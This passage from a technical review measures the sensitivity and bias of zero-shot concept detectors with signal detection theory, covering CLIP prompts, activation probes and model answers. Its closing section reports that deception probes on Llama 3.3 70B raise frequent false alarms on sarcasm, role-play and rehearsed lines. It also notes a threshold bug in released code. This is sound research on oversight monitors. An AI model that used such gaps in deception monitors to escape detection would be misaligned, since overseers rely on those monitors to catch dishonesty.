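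An average also gives bad templates as much influence as good ones. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to weight templates without labels, based on the idea that a suitable template should give pictures a high score for their best-matching class. Using that score without correction favoured templates such as "a example of a person practicing {}", even for a collection whose classes are places, because words for people are common in captions and people appear in many pictures of places.

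They therefore subtracted each prompt's average score on 20,000 random web pictures and on the unlabelled test pictures, giving the two averages equal weight. For each template, they took the highest corrected class score for each picture and averaged these scores over all the pictures. They then used a softmax to turn the averages into template weights.

| CLIP's average accuracy | ImageNet and four variants | Eleven specialised collections |
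|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| "A photo of {}." | 58.8% | 68.1% |
| 247 templates, equal weights | 60.5% | 69.0% |
| Templates that people chose for each task | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| 247 templates, weighted | 61.2% | 70.7% |
| Only the best-scoring templates | 61.2% | 71.2% |

Weighting matches the hand-picked templates, which people spent a year tuning on labelled data. The last row has a small advantage because Allingham and colleagues chose the cut-off for "best-scoring" using accuracy across the test collections, which a true zero-shot user could not do. For a detector, the subtraction alone would only move the criterion, but the weights can change d′ because they change the direction of the combined vector.

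*SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) chooses a wording separately for each picture. From 80 templates, it picks the one with the largest gap between the highest and lowest class scores. Ye and colleagues reason that when the background is misleading, a wording tied to the background will give the right and wrong labels similar scores, so a large gap suggests that the wording responds to the object itself.

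They tested this on pictures in which the background or another feature usually goes with one class, and measured accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds photographed on land. Averaged over five models, worst-group accuracy rose from 36.7 to 44.9 per cent for birds and from 75.3 to 80.6 per cent for hair colour in portraits. Averaging all 80 templates did worse on these groups than picking one at random (36.2 against 40.1 per cent for birds), as we would expect if many templates share the same fault. One of the five models, however, did best on birds with the full average.

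When a detector has two labels, choosing the largest gap means choosing the most extreme answer, right or wrong. A harmless picture therefore has 80 chances, one per wording, to get a badly wrong score. A developer who uses this method should set the threshold on scores selected in the same way.

**Correcting for label priors.** Some concepts appeared far more often than others in CLIP's training data, and CLIP may favour the common ones. In *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024), Zhu, Zhu and colleagues estimate how strongly CLIP favours each label, β_k, and subtract ln β_k from that label's score. To find β without labelled pictures, they group pictures by CLIP's answers, average the probabilities in each group, and solve for the β that would produce those averages. They repeat this with the corrected answers until β settles.

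This step alone raised average accuracy on ten collections from 65.1 to 68.4 per cent, and on ImageNet from 68.7 to 69.7. Between any two labels, the step only moves the dividing line. If β is 0.9 for "everyday object" and 0.1 for "weapon", the line moves by ln 9, or 2.2. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, that is a shift of 0.022 in cosine similarity, more than half the gap between the averages in the weapon example. The correction gives every label the same prior probability, which suits test collections with balanced classes. It could cause many false alarms for a concept as rare as weapons in holiday photographs.

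Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors*, make the prior depend on what else is in the picture. Their software takes CLIP's most confident label, say "tennis racket", and raises the scores of labels that often appeared with it in earlier pictures. Mean average precision rose from 57.3 to 69.2 with one version of CLIP and from 62.6 to 71.8 with another. This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift in criterion can't explain the gain. But the same correction raises the score for "fork" in any picture with a dining table, even if the picture has no fork.

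### A crossed experiment

Most of these results are accuracies, so they can't tell a developer what rewording did to one particular detector. An experiment that applies every wording to the same labelled cases can:

1. Collect cases with and without the concept, and include matched negatives such as kitchen knives.
2. Write perhaps ten wordings that should mean the same thing.
3. Add controls, such as the neutral prompt "a photo" and unrelated prompts like "a photo of a bicycle".
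4. Score every case with every prompt.
5. Set one threshold using the first wording, and keep it for all the others.
6. Calculate H, F, d′, c and the AUROC for each wording.
7. Draw cases at random with replacement many times, recalculate everything for all wordings on each draw, and use the spread to put intervals on the differences.

The shared threshold is essential. If each wording had its own, a shift in the scores would disappear before anyone could measure it.

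Testing every wording on the same cases makes the comparison more precise. With 200 positives and 200 negatives, a d′ of 2.0 has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.3. Comparing two wordings on separate sets of that size would give an interval of about ±0.4 for the difference, barely narrow enough to tell 2.0 from 1.5. On the same set, much of the chance variation affects both wordings alike and cancels out of the difference.

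| | Pure shift | Change of concept |
|---|---|---|
| d′ and AUROC | The same, within error | Usually different |
| c at the shared threshold | Different | Often different |
| H and F | Move along one ROC curve | Usually move to another curve |
| Change in score, case by case | Nearly equal for all cases | Larger for some kinds of case |
| Order of the cases | The same | Different |

The last two rows matter because two wordings can have the same d′ by coincidence. On a mixed set of weapons, "a photo of a gun" may miss the knives and "a photo of a blade" may miss the guns, yet both could have a d′ of 1.5. The correlation between their scores, calculated separately for positives and negatives, would show the difference. A change of wording can also stretch all the scores by the same factor. Individual scores then change by different amounts, but the order of the cases and the AUROC stay the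 same, so a new threshold is enough to correct for the change.

The controls test the cases as well as the prompts. "A photo" should have an AUROC near 0.5. If it reaches 0.7, the pictures with weapons look more like photographs than the others, and part of the weapon prompt's apparent sensitivity comes from that difference. A high AUROC for "a photo of a bicycle" would point to some other difference between the two sets. AUROC suits the controls better than d′ because an unrelated prompt may have no scores above the shared threshold.

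*A Disease-Centric Vision-Language Foundation Model for Precision Oncology in Kidney Cancer* (2025) comes fairly close to this design. It used 100 prompts for each class, repeatedly paired one positive and one negative prompt at random to form a classifier, and reported the average performance with a 95 per cent interval. This shows how much the result depends on wording. Separating bias from sensitivity would also require the hit and false-alarm rates of each prompt pair.

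The design works for activation probes too. The developer rewords the question or the contrasting sentences, builds a direction from each version, and scales the directions to the same length before applying the shared threshold.

### Predicting performance without labels

Labelled cases are what a developer of a zero-shot probe usually lacks. Robbins, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Will It Zero-Shot?*, tried to predict from a class's name alone how accurately CLIP would recognise it. They had a language model write varied captions for the class and for similar classes, and an image generator made twenty pictures of each. They then checked whether the step from one class to another had the same direction in pictures as in text:

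cos(I − Ī_j, T_i − T_j)

I is the vector of one generated picture of class i, Ī_j is the average vector of the pictures of class j, and T_i and T_j are the text vectors for the two classes. Each picture's score was its lowest value over all the other classes, which marks the most likely confusion. The average of these scores was combined with a second score for how closely each class's pictures group together and how far they are from the nearest other class.

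On ten collections, the combined score had a rank correlation with CLIP's real accuracy of between 0.25 and 0.79. A version that used captions instead of generated pictures had a correlation of between −0.10 and 0.60, so text alone is a poor guide. A simpler method is to measure CLIP's accuracy on the generated pictures. In Robbins and colleagues' own figures for CLIP, the combined score was better than this method on four collections, equal on one and slightly worse on five, although they say it is better on most. The generated pictures therefore seem to matter more than the formula.

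For the Tornado, a military aircraft, the generator drew storms, and the prediction was far too low. For apple pie, it drew neat, obvious pies, while many of the real photographs showed small pastries or deconstructed desserts, and the prediction was too high. Someone looking at the generated pictures would catch the first mistake, but would need to know what the real photographs look like to catch the second.

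The predictions also depend on the alternatives. For the spotted lanternfly, an invasive insect, the tool predicted 63 per cent accuracy against similar-looking insects and 78 per cent against endangered species.

These correlations compare different classes, so they don't show that the method can choose between two wordings for the same class. There is less evidence on whether it can. Ye and colleagues found that templates with larger gaps between labels tended to do better on the group of portraits with the worst results, in all five models. Allingham and colleagues hoped their average template score would predict how well their method would do on a new collection, but found no significant relationship.

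A developer could still run the crossed experiment on generated pictures, with and without a weapon, and discard any wording that fails even on those. Setting the threshold with generated pictures is harder. If they resemble captions more closely than ordinary photographs do, their scores will all be too high, and a threshold based on them will miss weapons in real photographs.

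## Why a model's answer can differ from what a probe reads

A direct question and an activation probe can give very different results for the same model and the same cases. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the small open model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions contained a single change that made the inference invalid. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, on argument structures that were not in the probe's training data.

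The probe measures what is in the model's representation, meaning the information that a simple rule can decode from its activations. An answer also depends on the readout, the further processing that turns those activations into a preference for "yes" or "no", and on a threshold for that preference. A direct question can therefore fail even when the information is there. (The probes in this section learned from labelled cases, so they aren't text-prompted. They are useful here because they show how much there is to detect.)

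### When only the threshold is wrong

For a yes/no question, we can measure the preference as a margin:

m = ln P("yes") − ln P("no")

A model that gives its more likely answer outputs "yes" whenever m is above zero. Qwen3-0.6B's margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.887 and a d′ of 1.72. But they averaged 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and none was negative.

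When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold from zero to about 2.9, accuracy rose to 81 per cent. This is close to what signal detection theory predicts. With equal numbers of positives and negatives and an unbiased threshold, accuracy should be Φ(d′/2), which here is Φ(0.86), or 80.5 per cent.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.4 per cent, but the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893, so the examples mainly shifted the criterion. Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90.2 per cent, more than any threshold on the original margins achieved, so the reasoning probably added information.

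The right threshold depends on the wording of the question. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and answer order, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93). A threshold fitted to one wording gave 77 to 83 per cent accuracy on wordings with similar margins, but 63 to 75 per cent on others.

The probe's AUROC of 0.964 somewhat overstates how well the model checks logic. With the premises removed, a probe still reached 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions were implausible on their own.

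### When the answers order the cases backwards

In *Represented but misread*, Jochen Laubrock of the University of Potsdam reports a fault that no threshold can correct. Laubrock asked six open base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. Laubrock then repeated the test on the post-trained versions of these models, which their developers had trained further to act as assistants. The score was the margin between the German words for "AI" and "human", averaged over both orders of the two options, and Laubrock calculated d′ from the AUROC of this score.

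| d′ of the answers, base → post-trained | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
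| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |
| *Median d′ of probes* | *1.35* | *2.66* | *3.70* |

Probes separated the classes well in every model. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did too, which means the evidence was largely ordinary vocabulary and style, but the models' answers barely reflected it.

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change over the six models was −0.34, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Over three different prompts the average change was −0.29, but d′ fell with every prompt in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. The average decline is fairly well established, but we can't use it to predict how d′ will change in a particular model.

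Many of the d′ values are below zero, which a bias cannot explain. A bias towards "human" would lower every text's "AI" score by the same amount. The order of the scores would not change, so neither would the AUROC or the sign of d′. Post-trained Qwen3 has a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper texts, which corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(−1.01/√2), or 0.24. This means that a random AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a random human text only 24 per cent of the time.

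This argument requires scores, or rates at many thresholds, because a single pair of rates can fall below chance for a different reason. If the "present" curve is wider than the "absent" curve, the hit rate drops below the false-alarm rate at very low thresholds, even when the AUROC is above 0.5. Laubrock's d′ avoids this problem because it is calculated from the AUROC.

A model can have a badly placed threshold and also rank texts in the wrong order. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95 per cent of the texts. Moving the threshold would have made the answers vary, but where d′ was negative, more of those answers would have been wrong than right on a balanced set.

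Laubrock's pilot work with four commercial models included examples of both a badly placed threshold and ratings that ordered the messages wrongly. None of the four labelled more than 16 per cent of the AI-written chat messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings still ordered the messages with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have helped. GPT-5.4-mini's AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.34, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so changing its threshold would not have helped.

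The reversal seems to come from the features the models associate with AI writing. On the chats, most post-trained models gave higher "AI" scores to messages with long words and many nouns and adjectives, although in this collection the human messages had more long words and adjectives. Laubrock suggests the models may have learned an outdated stereotype of AI text as formal and impersonal, but didn't test this directly. The useful cues also differ between kinds of text. Even a probe trained on the newspaper segments ordered the chats backwards, with a d′ of about −0.5.

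### How training changes the readout

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements. Laubrock asked the same models whether sentences such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, using 748 pairs of true and false statements. The highest measurable d′ with this many pairs is 4.54.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Answers, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
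| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

Probes decoded the truth perfectly in all six base models, but four of the models answered poorly. Post-training largely or completely fixed the answers of all four. The two Gemma base models put little probability on "true" or "false", so their figures are less certain.

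Part of the explanation may be that the base models ignored the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. Its d′ was −1.28 in the OLMo 2 base model and −1.43 in the Apertus base model, as we would expect if it responded to whether the city and the country belong together. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the same kind of probe had a d′ of +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus.

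The fine-tuning data may explain why post-training would help with negation but harm judgments of authorship. The data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI.

To test this explanation, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 labelled judgments of news texts. With correct labels, d′ rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. But on the chats, correct labels produced a d′ of −0.58. Probes could still decode the authorship of the chats about as well as before (1.32 compared with 1.42), so the information had not disappeared. The model's scores for individual chats correlated at 0.68 with those of a probe for AI-written news fitted before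 the fine-tuning. The model had apparently learned a readout that suits news and applied it to chats, where it points the wrong way. This is good evidence that a small amount of training can set the direction of a readout, but it doesn't show that the original post-training harmed the readout in the same way.

Since a probe shows only that information can be decoded, Laubrock also swapped activations between base and fine-tuned versions of Apertus and OLMo 2. Halfway through the network, swapping the activations for the question and answer cue after the textbook summary transferred the whole difference in d′, while swapping those for the summary changed almost nothing. But in the lower layers of Apertus, swapping the summary's activations transferred part of the change, and in OLMo 2, swapping the activations for a negated statement transferred up to 82 per cent of the repair. Post-training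 can therefore alter the representation as well as the readout.

### Does a stated base rate move only the criterion?

Laubrock also tested the theory's assumption that bias changes only c, by telling the models what share of the texts came from an AI and by swapping the order of the two answer options. The table gives the average absolute change.

| Change to the prompt | Change in c | Change in d′ |
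|---|---|---|
| Stated share of AI texts, 20% → 80% | 1.19 | 0.14 |
| Order of the two answers | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Adding a sentence about the share | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Raising the stated share moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so c could not move. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but 28 of the 72 were larger than chance would explain, so the assumption holds only roughly. A change of 0.14 is small compared with 1.19 but not with the average post-training effect of 0.34, so Laubrock compared models only on identical prompts.

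Going from 20 to 80 per cent changes the odds of an AI text from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so an ideal observer would raise the log-odds for every text by ln 16, or 2.77. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models overreacted, raising them by 3.67 to 10.93.

The size of the shift also depended on the wording. Post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 when the sentence named the share of AI texts first, and by 5.61 when it named the share of human texts first. For OLMo 2 the figures were 5.39 and 4.37. In the post-trained models the shift varied considerably from text to text, which would not happen if only the criterion had changed. Some of the overreaction occurs because post-trained models generally give more extreme log-odds. Still, a developer who writes "about 1 per cent of these messages are harmful" into a prompt can't assume that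 the model will adjust its threshold correctly.

### Models deciding whether to act

A criterion is hard to compare between tests because it depends on each test's mix of cases. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues address this with FlipAct, a set of 1,880 questions with a common scale of evidence. Each question describes a situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. If v is the state of the situation, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by x, the evidence for acting is

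ΔU = |v| − |v + x|

and "yes" is correct when ΔU is above zero. For a very dry room, v is −2. A humidifier that adds 2 brings it to normal, so ΔU is 2. In a dangerously wet room, where v is +3, the same humidifier makes matters worse and ΔU is 3 − 5 = −2. Both questions require knowing what a humidifier does, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

For each model, they fitted the curve

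P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ΔU − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ measures the criterion, which is the level of evidence at which the model says "yes" half the time. A positive τ means the model is biased toward answering "no".

In fits to 44 open models, sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family, for example from 0.34 for Qwen3-4B to 0.58 for Qwen3-32B. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion (τ), 18 were biased against acting. Size doesn't determine the criterion, since τ was +2.18 for one release of Mistral-Small-24B and −1.10 for another.

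The curve fits these models only roughly. The typical share of "yes" answers jumped from 13 per cent at a ΔU of −1 to 40 per cent at 0, then hardly rose, reaching 46 per cent at +3. The models responded to the direction of a tool's effect but mostly ignored its size. In nine of the 21 models, the share of "yes" answers never reached half, so τ marks a crossing that appears only in the fitted curve. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign and rank of τ.

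Some of the reluctance was merely a preference for the word "no". To measure this, they also asked reversed questions, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", where "no" means act. A preference b for "no" raises τ on the normal wording and lowers it on the reversed one:

τ_normal = τ_d + b, τ_reversed = τ_d − b

Half the sum gives τ_d, the reluctance to act, and half the difference gives b. For four of the 16 models tested, b was between 3 and 4 and τ_d was close to zero. The other 12 still showed this reluctance. Anyone who uses a direct question as a detector can run the same check by also asking whether the content is *free* of the concept.

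Dong and colleagues then tried to change the two quantities separately. They first added a vector to a model's activations that pushed it towards "yes", and trained an ordinary copy to imitate the result. In another experiment, they trained the model on the correct answers. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on questions held back from training:

| | a | τ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.47 | +2.33 | 60% |
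| Imitating the pushed model | 0.55 | −2.11 | 64% |
| Trained on correct answers | 1.09 | −0.02 | 78% |

Imitation moved the criterion but did not significantly change sensitivity in any of the four models tested. The shift carried over to all 23 scorable combinations of model and outside test. Accuracy improved where a model had acted too rarely and usually fell or stayed level where it had acted too often. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, but that gain did not carry over to the outside tests. When the answer was a single word, adding a constant to that word's score worked as well as pushing the activations, so developers who can read the scores need only a threshold in that case.

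### Sampling temperature is not a threshold

Cacioli ran experiments with 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0. Raising the temperature changed both the criterion and the AUROC. If it had changed only the criterion, the AUROC should have changed by no more than 0.016.

For the Llama-3 base model on one set of questions, AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.857 at a higher temperature, while c went from −2.51 to −1.43 and the share of right answers fell from 59.2 to 33.6 per cent. Some of the wrong answers added at higher temperatures are probably so unlikely that their low scores make them easy to tell from right ones. The higher AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the model had more knowledge.

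When Cacioli told the models to be cautious, the criterion hardly moved, sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25, and the two instruction-tuned models refused 8 to 11 per cent of the questions. Cacioli tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the score mixed correctness with fluency, so these effects may differ in size elsewhere.

For a yes/no question about a fixed text, where "yes" and "no" are the only options, the probability of "yes" at temperature T is 1/(1 + exp(−m/T)), where m is the margin. With a margin of 2, this is 88 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 73 per cent at 2. It stays above half at any temperature, so the likelier answer never changes.

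### Choosing a remedy

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues compare a trained probe with the model's margin to distinguish three faults. Their results, along with those of Laubrock and of Dong and colleagues, suggest a remedy for each fault.

| Fault | AUROC of a trained probe | AUROC of the margin | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | High | High | A new threshold on the margin, or worked examples |
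| Readout | High | Near or below 0.5 | A reworded question, labelled examples, fine-tuning, or using the probe instead |
| Missing information | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | More context, written reasoning, or a more capable model |

Villuri and colleagues produced a readout fault by asking Qwen3-4B to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no". With one order of the options, the margin's AUROC was 0.03, and no threshold could raise accuracy above about 50 per cent. Reversing the answers would have worked almost perfectly, but a developer would need labelled cases to know to do so. When Qwen3-0.6B had to track an ant through four to six moves on a grid, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. In this case, the model had little information for any readout to use.

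The faults can also occur together, or affect only some cases. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined only cases in which a model gave the wrong value. In one setting, a probe on the final layer still recovered the right value in 74 per cent of them, when guessing would have been right about 2 per cent of the time. A new threshold won't fix this kind of fault. Sometimes the model simply doesn't answer in the expected form. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the logic questions was 85 per cent, partly because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither "yes" nor "no". Reading its margins with a fitted threshold gave 94 per cent.

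*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) warns that a probe may fail because its training went wrong, even though the model represents the information. A low AUROC is more convincing evidence of missing information if the same kind of probe succeeds on an easier version of the task, as it did when the ant made only two or three moves (0.70). It is also a mistake to assume that the model has already settled on an answer just because a probe can decode it.

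A developer can run the same comparison on a text-prompted probe, using its score in place of the margin. If a trained probe separates the cases and the text-prompted one doesn't, the description has produced the wrong direction and needs rewriting.

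## False alarms from things that resemble or accompany the concept

A probe's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless cases the test contains, so even a probe with the right direction can do much better in a test than in use. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports results for HERALD, a detector that uses a language model's activations to identify harmful prompts. With each of four underlying models, HERALD raised no false alarms on sets of programming tasks and school mathematics problems, but it flagged between 2.9 and 6.1 per cent of Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. Few harmful requests look like a school mathematics problem, so the absence of false alarms on such problems is little evidence of how HERALD would treat a harmless question about poisons.

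### One probe, many values of d′

A new set of negatives replaces one of the two distributions that d′ compares. If the positives and the threshold stay the same, so does the hit rate, and the whole difference in d′ between negatives 1 and negatives 2 comes from their false-alarm rates:

d′₁ − d′₂ = z(F₂) − z(F₁)

Suppose a weapon probe flags 84 per cent of weapons, 2 per cent of random holiday photographs, and 60 per cent of pictures of toy guns and kitchen knives. On any mixture of the two kinds of non-weapon picture, its false-alarm rate is the average of 2 and 60 per cent, weighted by each kind's share of the mixture.

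| Negatives | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Random holiday photographs | 2% | 3.0 |
| The same, with one lookalike in every 100 | 2.6% | 2.9 |
| A toy shop's catalogue, half of it lookalikes | 31% | 1.5 |
| Only toy guns and kitchen knives | 60% | 0.7 |

A test on ordinary photographs would hardly register the lookalikes, because it would contain so few of them. (The splits of the POPE test, which differ in how plausible the absent objects are, showed a milder version of this effect.)

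### CLIP scores for parts that are missing

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured how much of a CLIP score comes from the concept itself and how much from things that usually accompany it. They chose a class, a part that normally belongs to it, and another class that lacks the part. For example, they compared the scores for "tail" on tiger cats with a visible tail, tiger cats without a visible tail, and gondolas. They tested nine or ten such combinations from each of three collections, MonumAI (buildings), CUB (birds) and ImageNet.

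| | Part present | Same class, part absent | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is how often the pictures without the part scored higher than those with it. A score with no information about the part would fail about half the time. The gap between the two classes is at least twenty times the gap within a class, so CLIP's score for "tail" mostly reflects whether the picture shows the kind of thing that has a tail. Kazmierczak and colleagues call this concept hallucination.

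These averages can't be reliably converted to d′, because Kazmierczak and colleagues don't define the ± values they give with them, such as 18.16 ± 2.45. The ± could be the spread among pictures, among the combinations of class and part, or among the ten random draws they made for each combination. Only the spread among pictures for a single part would give a valid d′. However, Kazmierczak and colleagues also report AUROCs for pictures of the same class with and without the part, and these can be converted to d′ directly.

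| | Raw CLIP: AUROC | d′ | Corrected: AUROC | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.18 | 0.587 | 0.31 |
| CUB | 0.485 | −0.05 | 0.533 | 0.12 |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | −0.02 | 0.596 | 0.34 |

These figures may make CLIP look slightly worse than it is. Pictures in which a part is missing are more often close-ups, and Kazmierczak and colleagues think close-ups raise the score. Small parts such as a beak or a porthole are probably also harder to detect than a whole rifle.

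The corrected columns come from their method, CHILI. CLIP's image network divides a picture into patches, and the score is very nearly a sum of contributions A, one for each patch i, layer l and attention head h. CHILI gives each head a weight according to how well the patches where it contributes most overlap with an outline of the part:

w = average of 1 − exp(−α · overlap)

The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none, and α sets how quickly the weight rises. A filter removes isolated patches with extreme values, and the software then sums w·A instead of A, so heads that respond to the cat's surroundings count for less than heads that respond to its tail. The weights depend on outlined examples, so the corrected detector is no longer zero-shot.

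The gain is real but small, since a d′ of 0.34 means a hit rate of 57 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 43 per cent at an unbiased threshold. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully separate the object from its context.

They also used the scores in concept bottleneck models, which score a picture for a list of concepts and predict its class from those scores. With raw CLIP scores, such a model predicted the right ImageNet class 73.6 per cent of the time, and the correction lowered this to 72.8 per cent. The model was this accurate even though its scores did not show whether a given part was visible, because a score that reflects the class is very useful for predicting it. High accuracy on a downstream task is therefore weak evidence that a concept detector works.

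### How a background gets a score

CLIP's training explains why a setting can raise the score for an object that isn't there. If training moves a picture's vector towards the caption "a fork" and the picture also shows a dining table, the part of the vector that represents the table moves towards "a fork" too. Pictures of tables without forks counteract this only if the training data includes enough of them.

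Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, derive this pull from CLIP's training objective. They find that it grows with the pointwise mutual information of an object x and a setting z:

PMI(x, z) = ln [p(x, z) / (p(x) · p(z))]

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a rifle, one in 10,000 shows a shooting range, and one in 20,000 shows both. If rifles and ranges were independent, one picture in ten million would show both. The actual rate is 500 times as high, so the pair's PMI is ln 500, or about 6.2.

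To see the effect on a score, we can add an interaction term to the earlier sum for a rifle in a kitchen. It covers what the object and the background contribute only in combination. Leaving out a small remainder, the score is

t·v = t·(object) + t· + t·(interaction)

A picture of an empty shooting range has no rifle for the object part to score, but the background part still gives it a score for "rifle". Peng and colleagues show that pictures containing only a background produce scores for ImageNet objects.

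Their remedy, counterfactual calibration, estimates the background's own score and subtracts it:

new score = S(picture) − λ · S

The constant λ sets how much to subtract. The software estimates the background vector by comparing every patch with all the class names and averaging the patches, giving the most weight to those that match no class well. This requires no outlines or retraining. The software also combines the object part with other backgrounds, subtracts the score of each new background, and averages the results with the calibrated score of the original picture. The other backgrounds can come from a collection of scenes, other test pictures, or written descriptions.

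Peng and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, which contains images of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. With one version of CLIP, average accuracy rose from 64.9 per cent to between 80.0 and 83.7 per cent, depending on the source of the backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 34.6 per cent to between 65.7 and 79.2 per cent. The method helped less on UrbanCars, where cars appear in front of city or country scenes. When the background didn't fit the car, accuracy rose from 37.2 per cent to at most 48.0 per cent.

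These accuracies are for choosing between labels, so they don't give the d′ of a single-concept detector. As a simple model of what such a detector could gain, suppose a weapon adds 2 to the score, a shooting range also adds 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| | Average score, before | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no weapon | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen, weapon | 2 | 2 |
| Shooting range, no weapon | 2 | 0 |
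| Shooting range, weapon | 4 | 2 |

With a threshold of 1, subtracting the background lowers the false-alarm rate at empty shooting ranges from 84 to 16 per cent, but d′ within each setting stays at 2. Subtraction makes one threshold suitable for all settings, but it can't create a difference that the object part doesn't contain. For tiger cats with and without tails, there was almost no difference within the setting to begin with, so removing the background could not have helped much.

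### Deception probes on sarcasm, rehearsals and translations

In language models, the wording and framing of a conversation can cause false alarms, just as a background can. The best evidence concerns two deception probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). Both are linear classifiers trained on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

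Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built the instruction-pair probe by putting the same true statement after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. They trained the probe to tell from the statement's activations which instruction came before it. They left out the last five tokens of each statement. As *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) explains, the text then stops at a point like "The blue whale is the…", before it is clear whether the claim is true. The labels come entirely from the wording of the instructions, so this probe is closely related to text-prompted probes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the role-play probe on short scenes in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

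The instruction-pair probe looks excellent against easy negatives. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe and set its threshold to flag 1 per cent of 1,000 ordinary Alpaca requests. At that threshold, the probe detected 86.7 per cent of the deceptive answers in the role-play scenes, a d′ of 3.4 against Alpaca. However, *Did you lie?* (2026) found in its replication that the released code set the threshold on single tokens instead of whole answers. Correcting this lowered the hit rate on those scenes from 96 to 73 per cent.

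Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour by AI, ran both probes on answers they considered honest. Some of these answers contained false statements, but the model was openly following an instruction and not trying to mislead the user.

| Condition | What the model was asked to do | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Complete a fact with obvious irony | 87–100%, both probes |
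| Wrong answers only | Play a game in which answers must be wrong | 87–100%, both probes |
| Counterfactual | Give a counterfactual answer | 87–100%, both probes |
| Recital | Rehearse an actor's line, such as a made-up excuse | 87–100%, both probes |
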